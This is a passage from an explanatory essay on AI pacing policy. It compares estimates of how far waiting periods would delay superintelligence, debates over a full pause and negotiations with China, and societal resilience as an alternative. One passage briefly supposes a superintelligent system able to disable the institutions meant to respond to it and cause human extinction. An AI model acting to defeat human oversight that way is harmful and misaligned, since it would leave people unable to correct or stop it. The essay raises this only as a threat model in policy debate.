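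A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days. They too attribute the modest results to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he had hoped slowing down might give.

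All these figures depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody knows well. The distributions behind the medians are wide, and Lifland thinks the 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. For the longer waiting period, he also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Delaying a model would matter even less if people are the main constraint, but could matter much more if large training runs are.

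The estimate also measures only delay, which was not Anthropic's main stated purpose. Six weeks of better security might prevent a theft that would otherwise give the model to a rival or a criminal. A three-day delay could still come with a worthwhile reduction in harm, though Anthropic has published nothing that would let outsiders measure that reduction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's legislative proposals but calls even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate".

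### Whether to stop altogether

Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Lifland would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He names the MIRI draft as one possible basis for a deal. Another is his own group's plan, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

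They disagree mainly about how long safety will take. If a year or two is enough, the American lead might nearly cover it. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and no lead is that long, so he considers an agreement with China essential. He openly accepts that his plan would have the United States give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would agree.

Several people who run AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said something similar in February. Unlike the leading biologists of 1974, who paused together, Anthropic and OpenAI have so far delayed training separately, at different times and for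 different reasons. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become, which would require a way to measure that intelligence.

### Preparing for harm instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put the effort into institutional reform instead, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will mostly determine how fast it affects the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance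 on open-ended ones.

An important advantage of resilience is that it does not require knowing how the dangerous technology will be produced. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker's model is huge or tiny, wherever it was built, and even if it was made by a method nobody has thought of yet. Its managers can prepare without finding a chokepoint, defining superintelligence or getting China's agreement, although they need to know what kind of harm to expect and have enough time to prepare for it.

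People who favour a pause reply that society cannot absorb every harm. Resilience usually means limiting damage and recovering from it, and recovery is impossible after extinction. The scientists who warned about mirror life made a similar argument when they rejected containment as a sufficient safeguard. The MIRI researchers list human extinction among the dangers of superintelligence, and a system that could disable the institutions meant to respond to it would defeat most preparations. This reply is persuasive for anyone who thinks such a system is reasonably likely. It is not very persuasive for cyberattacks or fraud, where better defences may prevent more harm than a short delay in training.

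METR's finding of faster progress does not settle which of these dangers deserves more attention, because it concerned well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his co-authors already expect AI to do best. Rapid improvement on open-ended research would be much stronger evidence against their view. The two approaches are also more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence partly to give the world time to prepare, and organisations that have to replace their encryption could use that time too.
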